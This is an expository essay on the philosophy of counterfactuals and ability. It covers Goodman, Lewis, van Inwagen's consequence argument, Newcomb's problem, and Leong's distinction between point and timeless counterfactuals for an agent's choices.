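# What an Agent Would or Could Have Done: Point and Timeless Counterfactuals

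## Why a question about another choice has no answer until more is said

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have been the case had something been different. In "If she had left earlier, she would have caught the train", the "if" part, called the antecedent, describes a departure that never took place. People rely on counterfactuals when they assign blame, explain an accident or plan what to do next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes how philosophers have also based theories of causation, free will and knowledge on them. Many counterfactuals concern an agent's choice, and these raise a further difficulty because the agent had reasons for the choice, and those reasons had a history. Anyone who imagines the woman leaving early must imagine either the same woman acting out of character or a slightly different woman acting in character,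 and these can lead to different answers about what would have happened next.

A short exchange brings the difficulty out. You stand on top of a tall building with no safety net below. A companion says that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish: if you jumped, there would be a net, and you would live. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, remarks that neither speaker seems to have said anything false. But the two remarks share an antecedent and draw opposite conclusions from it, and that runs against a principle known as conditional non-contradiction. Write P > Q for "if P were the case, Q would be the case". The principle is then:

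so long as P is possible, not both (P > Q) and (P > not-Q).

Gallow keeps the principle and concludes that the speakers used similar words to make different claims. Your companion holds the bare pavement fixed and works out what a jump would lead to, while you hold fixed your wish to live and work out what would have had to happen earlier for you to jump. You are reasoning from a changed event to changes in what came before it, which philosophers call backtracking.

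There is some dissent on both points. Gallow takes the example from Frank Jackson, who thought that your remark about the net confused two kinds of conditional. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an indicative conditional, and anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot should accept it. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and it may well be false. Jackson classed your remark as an indicative and held that it is false as a counterfactual. He may be right about English, but it is still sensible to ask what it would take to get you off that roof, and the answer should include the net. As for conditional non-contradiction, David Lewis, whose work shaped most later writing on counterfactuals, once wrote a letter sketching a theory that rejects it, though he did not endorse the theory.

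### Which facts to keep

In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked how we get from a false antecedent to a definite conclusion. Suppose a piece of butter was never heated. It is true that if someone had heated it to 150°F, it would have melted, and false that it would have stayed solid. The simplest "if" of formal logic cannot distinguish these two claims, because it makes every conditional with a false antecedent true. To distinguish them, we have to add further facts to the antecedent, such as what butter is made of and how fats behave when warm. The conclusion then depends on which facts we add. It is also a fact that this piece of butter never melted, and if we add that, we have to conclude that it would have been solid at 150°F.

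When we suppose that someone had heated the butter, we have to drop the fact that it never melted. The natural reason is that the butter would have melted if someone had heated it, but that is itself a counterfactual. Goodman's problem is to say which facts and laws we may keep alongside the antecedent without using more counterfactuals to pick them out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the conditional "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", which depends on a dry match, oxygen, little wind and enough friction. Suppose the person holding the match wants no fire and would strike it only if it were wet. The match is in fact dry, yet it seems wrong to say that it would have lit. *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* (Rieger 2017) reports the reverse case, from J. L. Mackie. The match is wet, so it would not have lit if you had struck it, unless you are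 an observant person who never strikes a wet match without drying it first. In that case, it would have lit. In both cases, the condition the match would have been in depends on the character of the person striking it. This problem did not arise with the butter. When the antecedent is somebody's choice, the facts one might hold fixed include facts about the chooser, and holding those fixed may require changing other facts.

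In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) drew a sceptical conclusion from two counterfactuals that he credited, more or less, to Goodman. In one, Julius Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command during the Korean War; in the other, he would have used catapults. The first keeps Caesar's ruthlessness and the arsenal of the 1950s and lets him learn about modern weapons, while the second keeps what he knew about war and drops the modern arsenal. Quine thought that the facts about Caesar and Korea do not decide between them. On his view, a listener has to guess what the speaker means to preserve from a "sympathetic sense of the fabulist's likely purpose", and we hear about the bomb more often only because that version fits a lesson someone might want to teach. He was less sceptical about claims such as "this sugar would dissolve in water", where a theory of the sugar's structure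 makes the answer more stable, but in general he thought that counterfactuals had no place in the strict language of science.

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis drew a milder conclusion from the same pair of remarks about Caesar. Either remark is right in a suitable conversation, but nobody may assert both together. Counterfactuals are vague, and the context settles the vagueness, at least in part. Every current theory has adopted some version of this idea.

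The same paper has a more everyday example, which Lewis borrowed from Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous when nobody has provoked him, would help. Jack's temperament is the same in both cases, but he refuses if we assume the quarrel still happened and Jim set aside his pride for once, and he helps if we assume Jim was as proud as ever and there was no quarrel.

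Lewis accepts the backtracking argument in the setting where someone makes it, but he thinks it persuades us only briefly. If asked whether Jim's pride has done him any harm, people say it hasn't, because Jack would have turned him down anyway. That answer assumes the quarrel still happened. Lewis infers that there is a standard way of settling the vagueness, on which the past stays as it was and Jim "somehow" overcomes his pride, and a special way that lasts only as long as the conversation calls for it. He also noticed that English speakers using the special way tend to shift from "there would have been no quarrel" to "there would have to have been no quarrel". This is good evidence about how people speak, but it does not make the backtracking answer a mistake when somebody wants to know what Jim's asking would require, and Lewis does not use it to argue that.

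Rieger thinks context helps only a little. When a sentence contains "I" or "now", a name and a date can replace those words and remove the dependence on who is speaking and when. Nothing comparable works in general for a counterfactual, because the list of things to hold fixed can be arbitrarily complicated, and the speaker may have had no particular list in mind. Robert Stalnaker, who developed the other leading theory of counterfactuals, replied to this sort of complaint that a sentence may be open even though the claim someone makes with it on a given occasion is definite. The two positions are compatible, because Stalnaker's answer covers the cases in which context makes the claim definite, and Rieger's complaint applies to the others. In those cases, the speaker needs to say what changes, what stays the same, and what rule determines the rest.

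### Worlds, determinism and causal models

Three tools make specifications easier to state. The oldest is the possible world, a way that things could be or could have been, complete in every detail. A sentence is true at some worlds and false at others. Several rival theories share the truth condition in *Ordering Semantics* (1981), that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds at every closest world where its antecedent holds. Facts and context together determine which worlds are closest, and Lewis's ranking of worlds is one proposal about how they do so. In the rooftop example, your companion is right if the world where you jump onto bare pavement is closer to the actual one than the world where you jump into a net, and you are right if the net world is closer.

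The two might also tie. Quine's second pair of counterfactuals asks whether, if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi French. A world with two Italians seems no closer than a world with two Frenchmen. By Lewis's rule both answers are then false, whereas Stalnaker counts them as neither true nor false. Conditional non-contradiction allows at most one of two opposed counterfactuals to be true, and in a tie it may be that neither is. The principle needs the proviso "so long as P is possible" because, if no world contains the antecedent, the rule of closest worlds makes every counterfactual with that antecedent true, including opposed ones. This is awkward for anyone who asks about a choice that the description of a problem has already excluded.

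Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. Suppose the whole world is one number that grows by two every hour. It is 10 at noon, so it will be 12 at one o'clock. If it had been 11 at noon under the same law, it would have been 9 an hour earlier and odd at every hour before that. A history with the same morning as the actual one can therefore have 11 at noon only if the law fails once. Lewis's definition of determinism makes this general, since it says that two worlds that perfectly obey the same deterministic laws are alike at every time or at none. Gallow's definition is a little weaker. It says that two such worlds differ only if their initial conditions differ, which allows histories to begin differently and later merge. Under either definition, if the laws are deterministic, a world in which an agent chooses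 otherwise either has a different past, all the way back to the beginning, or contains a breach of the laws.

A structural causal model is more modest than a world. It consists of a few variables and, for each of them, an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. The equations run one way only, from cause to effect. Some variables have no causes inside the model, and the modeller sets these background conditions from outside. Jim and Jack need three variables, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no: Q for yesterday's quarrel, A for Jim's asking and H for Jack's helping. Let Jim want a favour, which he will ask for only if there was no quarrel. Then

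A = 1 − Q

H = A × (1 − Q)

Q is a background condition whose actual value is 1, so A and H are both 0, meaning that Jim does not ask and Jack does not help. There are two ways to make A equal to 1. An intervention replaces the equation for A, which represents Jim's pride, with A = 1 and leaves everything else alone. Jim then asks despite his pride, but Q is still 1, so H = 1 × 0 = 0 and Jack refuses. The other way is to change Q to 0 and keep both equations, including the one that represents Jim's pride. Then A = 1 and H = 1 × 1 = 1, so Jim asks and Jack helps.

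### Two problems with a predictor

How we read a counterfactual matters a great deal if someone has predicted your choice and arranged the world accordingly, though it rarely matters much in everyday life. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Weber State University's *Newcomb's Paradox* gives the rules as follows. There are two closed boxes. B1 contains $1,000, and B2 contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take what is in both boxes (two-boxing) or only what is in B2 (one-boxing). A week ago, a superior being predicted your choice. It put the million in B2 if it predicted that you would take only B2, and left B2 empty if it predicted that you would take both. You know that its past predictions have almost certainly been correct.

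| | Being predicted "only B2" | Being predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| You take only B2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The version in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) has a transparent box for the $1,000 and a predictor that has been right 90 percent of the time, whereas Nozick had two opaque boxes and spoke only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. The transparent box doesn't change the structure of the problem, and the predictor's accuracy needs to be a definite number only for calculations.

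Suppose that a woman takes only B2 and finds the million. What would she have received if she had taken both boxes? The table gives $1,001,000 if we keep the contents of the boxes as they were, and $1,000 if we let the prediction change with her choice. The rules determine what she gets for each pair of choice and prediction, but not which pair to use when we specify only that her choice was different.

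Newcomb's problem has a complication, which is that the choice does something by itself. Whatever B2 contains, a person who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than that same B2 would have yielded alone. In July 2018 Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on the online forum LessWrong, proposed a stripped-down variant, the Prediction Problem, that removes this. An artificial intelligence named Alpha scans you and predicts your action. A thousand people have played before you, and Alpha was right about every one of them. You then pull either a left or a right lever, and neither lever does anything. Alpha pays you $1 million if it predicted that you would pull the left one, and $1,000 if it did not. (A further version, for a predictor that sometimes errs, adds a ten-sided die.)

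Here the payout depends only on the prediction. The levers are worth the same if the prediction is held fixed, but differ by $999,000 if it is allowed to follow the choice. Leong first offered the problem as a way to find the flaw in the case for two-boxing. In a later note, Leong withdrew the suggestion that it can show which theory of decision is better, but kept it as an aid to intuition. The problem still illustrates how much can depend on an unstated specification, even without the withdrawn claim.

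### Where the names come from

The terms "point", "timeless" and "holistic" come from the same post, which GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates to 4 July 2018. In a point counterfactual, only the choice changes, when it is made, and everything earlier stays the same, including the agent's character and way of deciding. In a timeless counterfactual, the agent also changes, along with whatever depends on what the agent is like, so that the other choice fits its history. Leong first used "holistic" for the outcomes of timeless counterfactuals, but by the end of the post was also using it for the counterfactuals themselves.

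Six days later, Chris Leong (2018) stated the idea behind the distinction most briefly in *Newcomb's Problem In One Paragraph*. A person in a precise state can make only one decision, so considering several decisions means considering several slightly different versions of that person. Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, renamed "point" counterfactuals "decision" counterfactuals and "timeless" ones "raw", to show better where each kind comes from. A decision counterfactual is made by surgery on a causal model at the decision, while a raw counterfactual is made by building a different model, which has to be coherent as a whole.

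Leong's distinction between point and timeless counterfactuals does not exactly match the older examples. Your companion's answer, in which you jump and there is no net on the pavement, is close to a point counterfactual, and so is the reading in which Jim swallows his pride. The backtracking answers keep the agent the same and change the circumstances. In them, you still want to live, so there is a net on the pavement, and Jim is still proud, so there was no quarrel. A timeless counterfactual starts by changing the agent, and the circumstances change only so far as they depend on what the agent is like. In a timeless version of the rooftop example, the person on the roof would want to jump, and nobody would have had any reason to put up a net.

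## What it means that an agent could have chosen otherwise

Point and timeless counterfactuals both begin with a choice that the agent did not make, so both assume that the agent could have made it. Whether the agent could have done so is a separate question from what would have followed. An agent must answer both questions to make a decision, because it has to list the choices it could make and work out what would result from each before it can compare the results. In the model of Jim and Jack, the agent could set A to 0 or 1, and the result of each choice is the value H would take. Anna Salamon, another LessWrong writer, explains "could" in roughly this way, as the different settings of a node in a causal graph.

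### The facts that "can" leaves out

*The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis 1976) gives a well-known account of "can". To say that something can happen is to say that its happening is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts those are. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis could, relative to the corresponding facts about his own body, but not relative to a larger set of facts that included his never having learned the language.

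The same goes for Jim. He can ask Jack for help, relative to the facts that he has a voice and knows where Jack lives. If we add yesterday's quarrel and Jim's pride, his asking no longer fits the facts, since Q = 1 and A = 1 − Q give A = 0. People say both that such a man could have asked and that he couldn't have brought himself to ask, and each is true relative to its own set of facts. But the "could" claim doesn't specify whether his pride or the quarrel would have been different if he had asked, because the smaller set of facts leaves out both. Specifying that requires a "would" claim.

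Lewis's own example is Tim, who hates his grandfather, travels back to 1920 and waits to shoot him in 1921. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear shot at twenty yards. Down the street, Tom, an equally well-prepared sniper who is not a time traveller, is waiting for the grandfather's business partner. Both intended victims in fact lived on, the partner until 1934 and the grandfather until 1957. We say that Tom can kill the partner because we leave out what happened after 1921. Relative to the same sorts of facts, Tim can kill his grandfather. He seems unable to do so only because the grandfather's survival, which is in the future of 1921, is also in Tim's personal past, and we are used to including past facts and leaving out future ones. Lewis says we may use either set of facts, as long as we don't switch between them in the middle of an argument.

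Lewis thinks that fatalists, who hold that nobody can do anything except what they actually do, rely on a switch of this kind. It was already true in 1548 that Lewis would not vote Republican 428 years later, and a fatalist infers that he can't. Lewis replies that this is a fact about the future, though it is presented as a fact about the past. He treats foreknowledge similarly. Tim knows that he will fail, since he remembers his grandfather alive. But this knowledge consists of a belief and the further fact that the belief is correct, and only the belief is entirely about the moment when Tim is waiting with his rifle. The same distinction applies to Alpha, the predictor with the two levers. Alpha's prediction of "left" is a fact about the past, but whether the prediction is correct depends partly on which lever you pull.

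Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that if Lewis meant logical compatibility with the facts, his Finnish example fails. A man can speak a language he never learned without contradiction, and so can an ape with an ape's larynx. Counting the laws of biology among the facts seems to rule out the ape's speaking, but less clearly Lewis's, since it is hard to name a law that would stop an untrained man from producing Finnish sentences by an enormous fluke. The account probably needs "fits the facts" to mean more than logical consistency, but its main claim, that what someone can do is relative to a set of facts, survives the objection.

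### "Could have" as "would have, if"

An older proposal defines "could" in terms of "would". In 1912 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five, although he had done neither. There is obviously a difference between the two, and Moore suggested that it might be this:

S could have done X = S would have done X if S had chosen to.

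Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace this conditional analysis to David Hume in 1748 and report that it was widely accepted until J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer criticised it in the 1960s. The analysis appeals to people who want to reconcile free will with determinism. Even if Moore's choice that morning was inevitable, a different choice would have led to a different act, because choices are among the causes of acts. Moore was not certain that this was all we mean by free will.

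Austin's lecture *Ifs and Cans* begins by comparing the grammar of "I can if I choose" with that of "I pant if I run". From "I pant if I run" it follows that if I am not panting, I am not running, but it does not follow that I pant. From "I can if I choose" it does follow that I can, whether or not I choose to, and nobody would infer that if I can't, I don't choose to. The "if" resembles the one in "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether or not you want them.

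This shows that Moore was wrong to treat "if I had chosen" as a causal condition on "could", but not that "could have" can't be analysed as "would have, if". Austin conceded that this analysis had some plausibility, especially with "tried" in place of "chosen". He objected to that version with the example of a golfer who misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. The golfer doesn't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try. Nor does he mean that he would have holed it in other conditions, because he is talking about the conditions exactly as they were. A determinist will answer that something must have caused the miss, so the golfer could not have holed it. Austin replied that this belief in an explanation for everything is modern, and that the ordinary word "can" allows an ability to fail now and then for no reason. One can accept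 the example without accepting that abilities fail for no reason. As Lewis says of his two snipers, people often fail at things they are able to do. Holing the putt is compatible with the facts about the golfer's skill and the green, and it need not be compatible with every detail of his swing.

Austin also considered a man who read *Emma* the day before yesterday and is reading it again today. The man surely could have read it yesterday. It is much less clear whether he would have, since he had just finished it. To find out, we would have to ask about his motives and character as well as his abilities.

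Lehrer (1968) objects, conversely, that the conditional can be true of someone who can't do the act. Suppose a woman's phobia of red sweets is so strong that she can't even try to pick one up. She would succeed if she tried, so the conditional is true of her, but she can't take the sweet. The problem is clearer with a patient in a vegetative state. She would try to sit up only if she had recovered, and then she would succeed, but this hardly shows that she can sit up now. The conditional is true because she would have recovered if she tried. An analysis of "could" in terms of "would" therefore still faces the previous section's problem of saying what else changes when the choice or attempt changes.

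### The consequence argument

Lewis's answer to the fatalist relied on the fact about 1548 actually being about the future. If determinism is true, the fatalist can use a better fact, the positions of all the particles in 1548, which is about 1548 itself. Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, excludes facts that are covertly about other times by requiring that a description of the world's state at one time must, by logic alone, imply nothing about its state at any other time. Determinism is then the thesis that any such description, combined with the laws of physics, entails all the others.

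His example is a judge, J, who can spare a condemned criminal by raising his hand at a time T. J is not paralysed, drugged or under pressure. He thinks it over calmly and keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies. Let P₀ describe the state of the world at some moment before J was born, let P describe its state at T, and let L be all the laws of physics taken together. The argument, now known as the consequence argument, has six premises and a conclusion:

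1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If J had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. In that case, if J could have raised his hand, he could have made P false.
4. If he could have made P false, and P₀ and L entail P, he could have made "P₀ and L" false.
5. If he could have made "P₀ and L" false, he could have made L false.
6. He could not have made L false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, J could not have raised his hand.

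The first premise follows from the definition of determinism. The second holds because a raised hand is an observable difference, and so a difference in the state of the world. The third holds because raising the hand would be enough to make P false. The fourth holds because whatever is enough to make P false is also enough to make false anything that entails P.

For the fifth premise, Van Inwagen combines the defeat of the Spanish Armada in 1588 with the claim that he never visits Alaska. If both are true, he can make the combination false only if he can visit Alaska, because he can do nothing about the Armada. For the sixth, he imagines a physicist who can build an accelerator that would push protons past the speed of light but never does. Even if nothing ever travels faster than light, that is then not a law, because nobody can perform an experiment that would show a law to be false.

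A defender of Moore's analysis will say that J could have raised his hand, since he would have done so if he had chosen to. One of van Inwagen's premises must then be false when we translate every "could" in Moore's way. Van Inwagen replies that he has argued for each premise without assuming anything about the analysis, so if the translation makes a premise false, that is evidence against the translation. Austin's and Lehrer's objections to the analysis make this a strong reply.

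Lewis's reply, "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), accepts that if J had raised his hand under determinism, a law would have failed (the small miracle of his theory of counterfactuals), but denies that J was therefore able to break a law. *Lewis on what we can do* (Pruss 2010) identifies the principle that Lewis has to reject: if someone can do A, and B would be the case if they did A, then they can make B happen. The principle is too strong as it stands. You can stay in bed tomorrow, and the sun would rise if you did, but you can't make the sun rise. Lewis would still reject the principle if it were restricted to things that would not have happened otherwise, because on his view the law would have failed shortly before J's hand went up, and raising his hand would not have caused the failure.

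Lewis located the mistake in the argument by distinguishing two senses in which J could have made a proposition false. In the weak sense, J was able to do something such that, if he had done it, the proposition would have been false. In the strong sense, J's act itself, or something it caused, would have made the proposition false. On the weak sense, premise 6 is wrong, because J was able to do something such that a law would have failed. On the strong sense, premise 6 is right but premise 5 is wrong.

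The world that consists of a single number growing by two every hour shows why premise 5 fails in the strong sense. The number began even and is 10 at noon. If it were 11 at noon, that alone would mean that the even beginning and the law were not both true, but it would leave open which of the two was false. In the same way, a raised hand would be enough to make "P₀ and L" false without being enough to make L false. This is hard to see in the Alaska example, because a visit to Alaska by itself makes one half of the combination false.

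Šuster, in *Arguing about Free Will*, describes a distinction of this kind as the core of the main reply from compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if determinism is true. Van Inwagen objects that free action in a deterministic world would still require an ability to perform miracles. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis’s response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis on that point but argues that his view of the laws of nature gives him no way to rule out such an ability. Beebee would fill this gap with a broadly conditional account of what agents can do, a kind of account that opponents of compatibilism tend to reject. Any such account is a relative of Moore's proposal and has to deal with the golfer and the woman with the phobia.

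### The student who does not study

Even if van Inwagen is right that the judge could not have raised his hand, it does not follow that the criminal would have died if the judge had raised it. Leong's later post *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* describes a student who makes this mistake when choosing between studying for Friday's test and going to the beach. The universe is deterministic, so the result has been fixed since the beginning of time, and the student concludes that there is no point in studying.

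Leong answers that the result is fixed partly because the decision is fixed. If the student is going to pass, that is because the student is going to study. The student has inferred "the result is the same whatever I do" from "the result is fixed". This inference would be valid only if the result did not depend on the decision.

Leong explains the mistake by distinguishing two views of the universe. "Raw reality" is the universe as it is, with one choice and one result. (The word "raw" has a different use here from the one in "raw counterfactuals", Leong's later name for timeless ones.) "Augmented reality" is the same universe together with alternatives that we construct, and only in this view does the student have a choice to make. In a comment below the post, Leong puts the distinction in terms of sets:

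| | Possible worlds |
|---|---|
| Raw reality | one world, either {study and pass} or {beach and fail}, and the student does not know which |
| Augmented reality | {study and pass, beach and fail} |

A decision procedure compares the members of a set and picks the best, so it needs the augmented set. The student noticed that the raw set contains only one result and concluded that the augmented set does too.

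One reader asked why we need the augmented view when we could work out what kind of student passes without mentioning decisions. Leong replied that considering several possible realities already introduces counterfactuals, because only one of them is real. That seems right, but the augmented set also pairs each choice with an outcome, such as the beach with failing, and that pairing answers a "would" question. This is easy to miss here because a student who skips studying fails whether we change only the choice or change the student as well. Leong's augmented set for a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes pairs one-boxing with a million dollars and two-boxing with a thousand. If we changed only the choice and left the money where it was, the two-boxer would have $1,001,000.

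The student's choice is already settled in the sense that Leong calls effective pre-commitment. An agent has an effective pre-commitment whenever it must perform an action in the future, whether or not it has arranged to be bound. A formal pre-commitment is such an arrangement, like a binding contract, an asset put up as security or, for a program, a change to its own code. Under determinism, all agents are effectively pre-committed to everything they will ever do, though they may not know it until they decide. People ask for contracts because they are bad at predicting one another, but a perfect predictor doesn't need them.

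Effective pre-commitment bears on Newcomb's problem because almost everyone agrees that you should commit to one-boxing if you get the chance before the prediction, but they disagree about people who never had that chance. Leong advises these people to one-box anyway, and says they will then discover that they had been pre-committed to it all along. A two-boxer can reply that people who take both boxes likewise discover that they had been pre-committed to two-boxing. Effective pre-commitment explains how a predictor could be right about you, but since one-boxers and two-boxers are both pre-committed in this sense, showing that you should take one box requires a further argument.

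### How to describe an option

Relative to all the facts, a determined agent can do only one thing. But the agent does not know all the facts and still has to decide. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) looks for the sense of "can" that a theory of decision needs. If you fall out of a helicopter, you will hit the ground whatever you want or believe. But if you reach a fork on a hike, which way you go depends on your beliefs and desires, even if someone could have predicted it. On Schwarz's definition, an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it.

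This definition has an advantage over Moore's analysis, which did not cover whether the agent was in a position to make the choice. Lehrer's woman can take the sweet only if wanting to take it counts as a possible variation of her desires. Schwarz raises the same question about a person with a severe fear of spiders and leaves it open. He also notes that we should probably not read the two "woulds" in the definition as backtracking.

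An agent also needs a suitable description of each thing it can do. Suppose you find a shrub and wonder whether to eat one of its berries. They are in fact blueberries, but you think they might be poisonous tutsan berries. In one standard theory, the expected utility of an option X is

EU(X) = Σ U(O) × Cr(O/X),

where U(O) is how good an outcome is and Cr(O/X) is how confident you are of that outcome, given X. Let a blueberry be worth 1, poisoning −50 and walking on 0, and suppose you are 80 percent confident that these are blueberries. Then "eat a berry from this shrub" has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−50) = −9.2, and you should walk on. But "eat a blueberry" has an expected utility of 1, because given that you eat a blueberry, you will not be poisoned. That description is true of the same act, and it recommends eating the berry only because it includes a fact you don't know.

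A description can also contain too little. "Eat something" does not distinguish the berry from the cracker in your bag, and different acts need different descriptions. Schwarz considers the rule that something is an option only if you could rationally become certain of it just by deciding. This excludes "eat a blueberry", even if you have one berry of each kind in front of you and know that you can pick the right one by luck. But it also excludes nearly everything else. You can't become certain that you will raise your arm just by deciding to, since your muscles may have stopped working a moment ago.

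It is difficult to treat the decision itself, such as "decide to raise my arm", as the option, because agents cannot always describe their decisions. An expert marksman, for example, can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, all under his control, but he could not describe the decisions that distinguish them. Schwarz's solution is to add to the model a special proposition for each decision the agent can make. These propositions serve only as objects of choice and do not openly describe anything in the world.

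For Newcomb's problem, the simple rule about unknown facts is enough. Your options can include "take both boxes" but not "take both boxes with the million in B2", because you don't know what is in B2. Including the longer description would fix the contents of the box before anyone had asked whether they would have been different.

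## Point counterfactuals, which change the choice and keep the past

On the point reading, everything before the choice stays as it was, and the agent "magically" decides differently, as Leong puts it. The contents of B2 would therefore have been the same whichever option you took. If a woman who is thoroughly disposed to take one box had taken both, her disposition would have been just as strong a second earlier, and she would have acted against it. *Causal decision theories*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, describes nearly the same procedure for causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. You take the universe as it will be when you act, change only your physical act, and run the laws of physics forward.

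The definition leaves open how the decision comes to be different. We also can't keep everything before the act the same, because acts take time to begin. Lewis imagines a match that lies motionless, a foot from the striking surface, up to a certain moment. If someone had struck it at that moment and nothing earlier had changed, it would have had to travel a foot in no time. He therefore allows a short transition period before the antecedent, in which history may begin to differ from what actually happened.

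The transition can be long, and Jonathan Bennett criticized Lewis on this point. *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss 2003) illustrates it with Al Gore. If Gore had been president in November 2001, he would presumably have been president since January. But a different choice needs only a slight change in the brain a moment earlier. The prediction in Newcomb's problem was made a week before that, so it stays the same.

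### Lewis's ranking of worlds

The simplest way to make the point reading exact is to stipulate that the past stays as it actually was up to the transition period, that the antecedent comes true with as little change as possible, and that the actual laws hold from then on. Lewis thought this worked as well as anyone could ask in ordinary cases, but he hoped to get the same results from his more general rule about closest worlds. The stipulation can't handle "if kangaroos had no tails", which isn't about any particular time. It also rules out time travel and precognition by definition, which Lewis thought a theory of counterfactuals shouldn't do.

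Kit Fine had raised a serious objection to that rule in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a working button that would launch every American missile, and nobody could have stopped the attack. Then it seems true that if he had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But the actual world had no holocaust, so a world in which he presses the button and the signal fails in the wire resembles ours far more than a world in ruins does. If the closest worlds are those that most resemble ours, Lewis's rule makes the counterfactual false.

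Lewis replied that our everyday sense of resemblance is the wrong guide to closeness. We are more certain of the counterfactual than of any view about which worlds resemble ours, so we should use the counterfactual to work out what closeness must be. He assumed that the actual laws are deterministic and compared four worlds in which Nixon presses the button at the same moment.

| World | Breaches of the actual laws | Exact match with actual history |
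|---|---|---|
| One small miracle: a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain and the missiles fly | One small breach | Everything before the breach |
| No miracle | None | None at any time |
| Two small miracles: the neurons fire, and then the signal vanishes in the wire | Two small breaches | Everything before the first breach |
| Cover-up: the neurons fire, the signal vanishes, and so does every trace of the deed | One small breach and one enormous one | Everything except a short stretch around the deed |

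We want the world with one small miracle to come out closest. Lewis found that it does if we judge closeness by these criteria, in order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied breaches of the actual laws.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the facts match exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local and simple breaches of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that we care about greatly.

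The world with the cover-up fails on the first criterion. It requires removing Nixon's fingerprint, rewriting his memory, replacing the click on the tape, cooling the wire and altering the light that has already left through the window, and each of these needs a different kind of miracle. The world without miracles fails on the second, since under determinism it never exactly matches the actual world, and nothing guarantees that the differences shrink as we go back. The world with two small miracles fails on the third. Its extra miracle prevents the holocaust but gains no exact match, since the wire is still slightly warm and Nixon is still trembling. It gains only approximate similarity, which hardly counts. The analysis therefore implies that the missiles would have flown, which Fine agreed is the right result.

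In the closest world where Nixon presses the button, he has the same character and the same reasons not to press it as he actually had. Under our laws, those reasons would have stopped him, but a brief event in his brain violates those laws. A "miracle" in this sense is an event in one world that violates the laws of another. The event in Nixon's brain violates our laws but not those of the world where it happens, since no world violates its own laws.

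Pruss complains that Lewis rigged the criteria to give the right answer about Nixon. Lewis would probably accept this, since he chose them to fit counterfactuals he already accepted. He also meant them to produce an asymmetry between past and future that he had not built in. None of the criteria mentions the past or the future, yet the world they rank closest keeps our past and loses our future. Lewis explained this by the traces that events leave. A small breach of the laws is enough to depart from actual history, but rejoining it exactly requires removing every trace of the departure, and traces spread quickly. He thought that an event leaves very many separate combinations of traces, each enough, given the laws, to guarantee that the event happened. In a world that consists of a single atom, rejoining is no harder than departing, and Lewis accepted that the past there would be no more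 independent of the present than the future is.

### An egg that nobody cracked

The claim about traces turned out to be the weak point. Elga's *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* tests it with an example in which Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 the egg is cooked. To say what would have happened if she hadn't cracked it, Lewis needs the closest world to be one where a few neurons fire just before 8:00 and Gretta puts the egg back in the refrigerator.

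Elga constructs a rival by taking the exact state of the world at 8:05, moving a few molecules in the pan, and running the laws backwards. Without the change, the egg would uncook itself while vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converged on it and threw it back up into its shell. This requires extremely precise coordination among the molecules, which the change disrupts. The moved molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the waves never form. Further back from 8:05, the egg sits in the pan, cools and rots.

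In the ordinary order of time, this history begins long ago, when a rotten slime formed on the pan. The slime gradually became fresher and then warmer, until at 8:05 it looked like a freshly fried egg. Light from the walls and furniture left through the window carrying an image of Gretta cracking an egg, and Gretta remembered cracking it, but she never did. So even all the traces of an event, together with the laws, do not guarantee that it happened.

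This world contains only a small miracle and matches the actual world perfectly after 8:05, so Lewis's first two criteria give us no reason to think that the world where Gretta puts the egg back is closer. If this rival world were closest, there would have been a cooked egg in the pan at 8:05 even if she hadn't cracked one. Elga's example generalizes, because milk mixing into coffee, glasses shattering and balloons popping are all sensitive in the same way to tiny changes in how they end.

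Pruss accepts the example but points out that it is a special case, since its antecedent is that something did not happen. In his own example, Nixon presses the button after an agonised decision that depended on a single neuron. The Soviets have buried a thousand independent devices along the cable, any of which will cut off the signal. Surely, if none of the devices had been activated, there would have been a holocaust. But keeping them all from reacting to a signal would take a thousand breaches of law, whereas if one neuron in Nixon's brain fails to fire, there is no signal to activate them. On Lewis's criteria the neuron's failure is the smaller change, and in the resulting world there is no holocaust.

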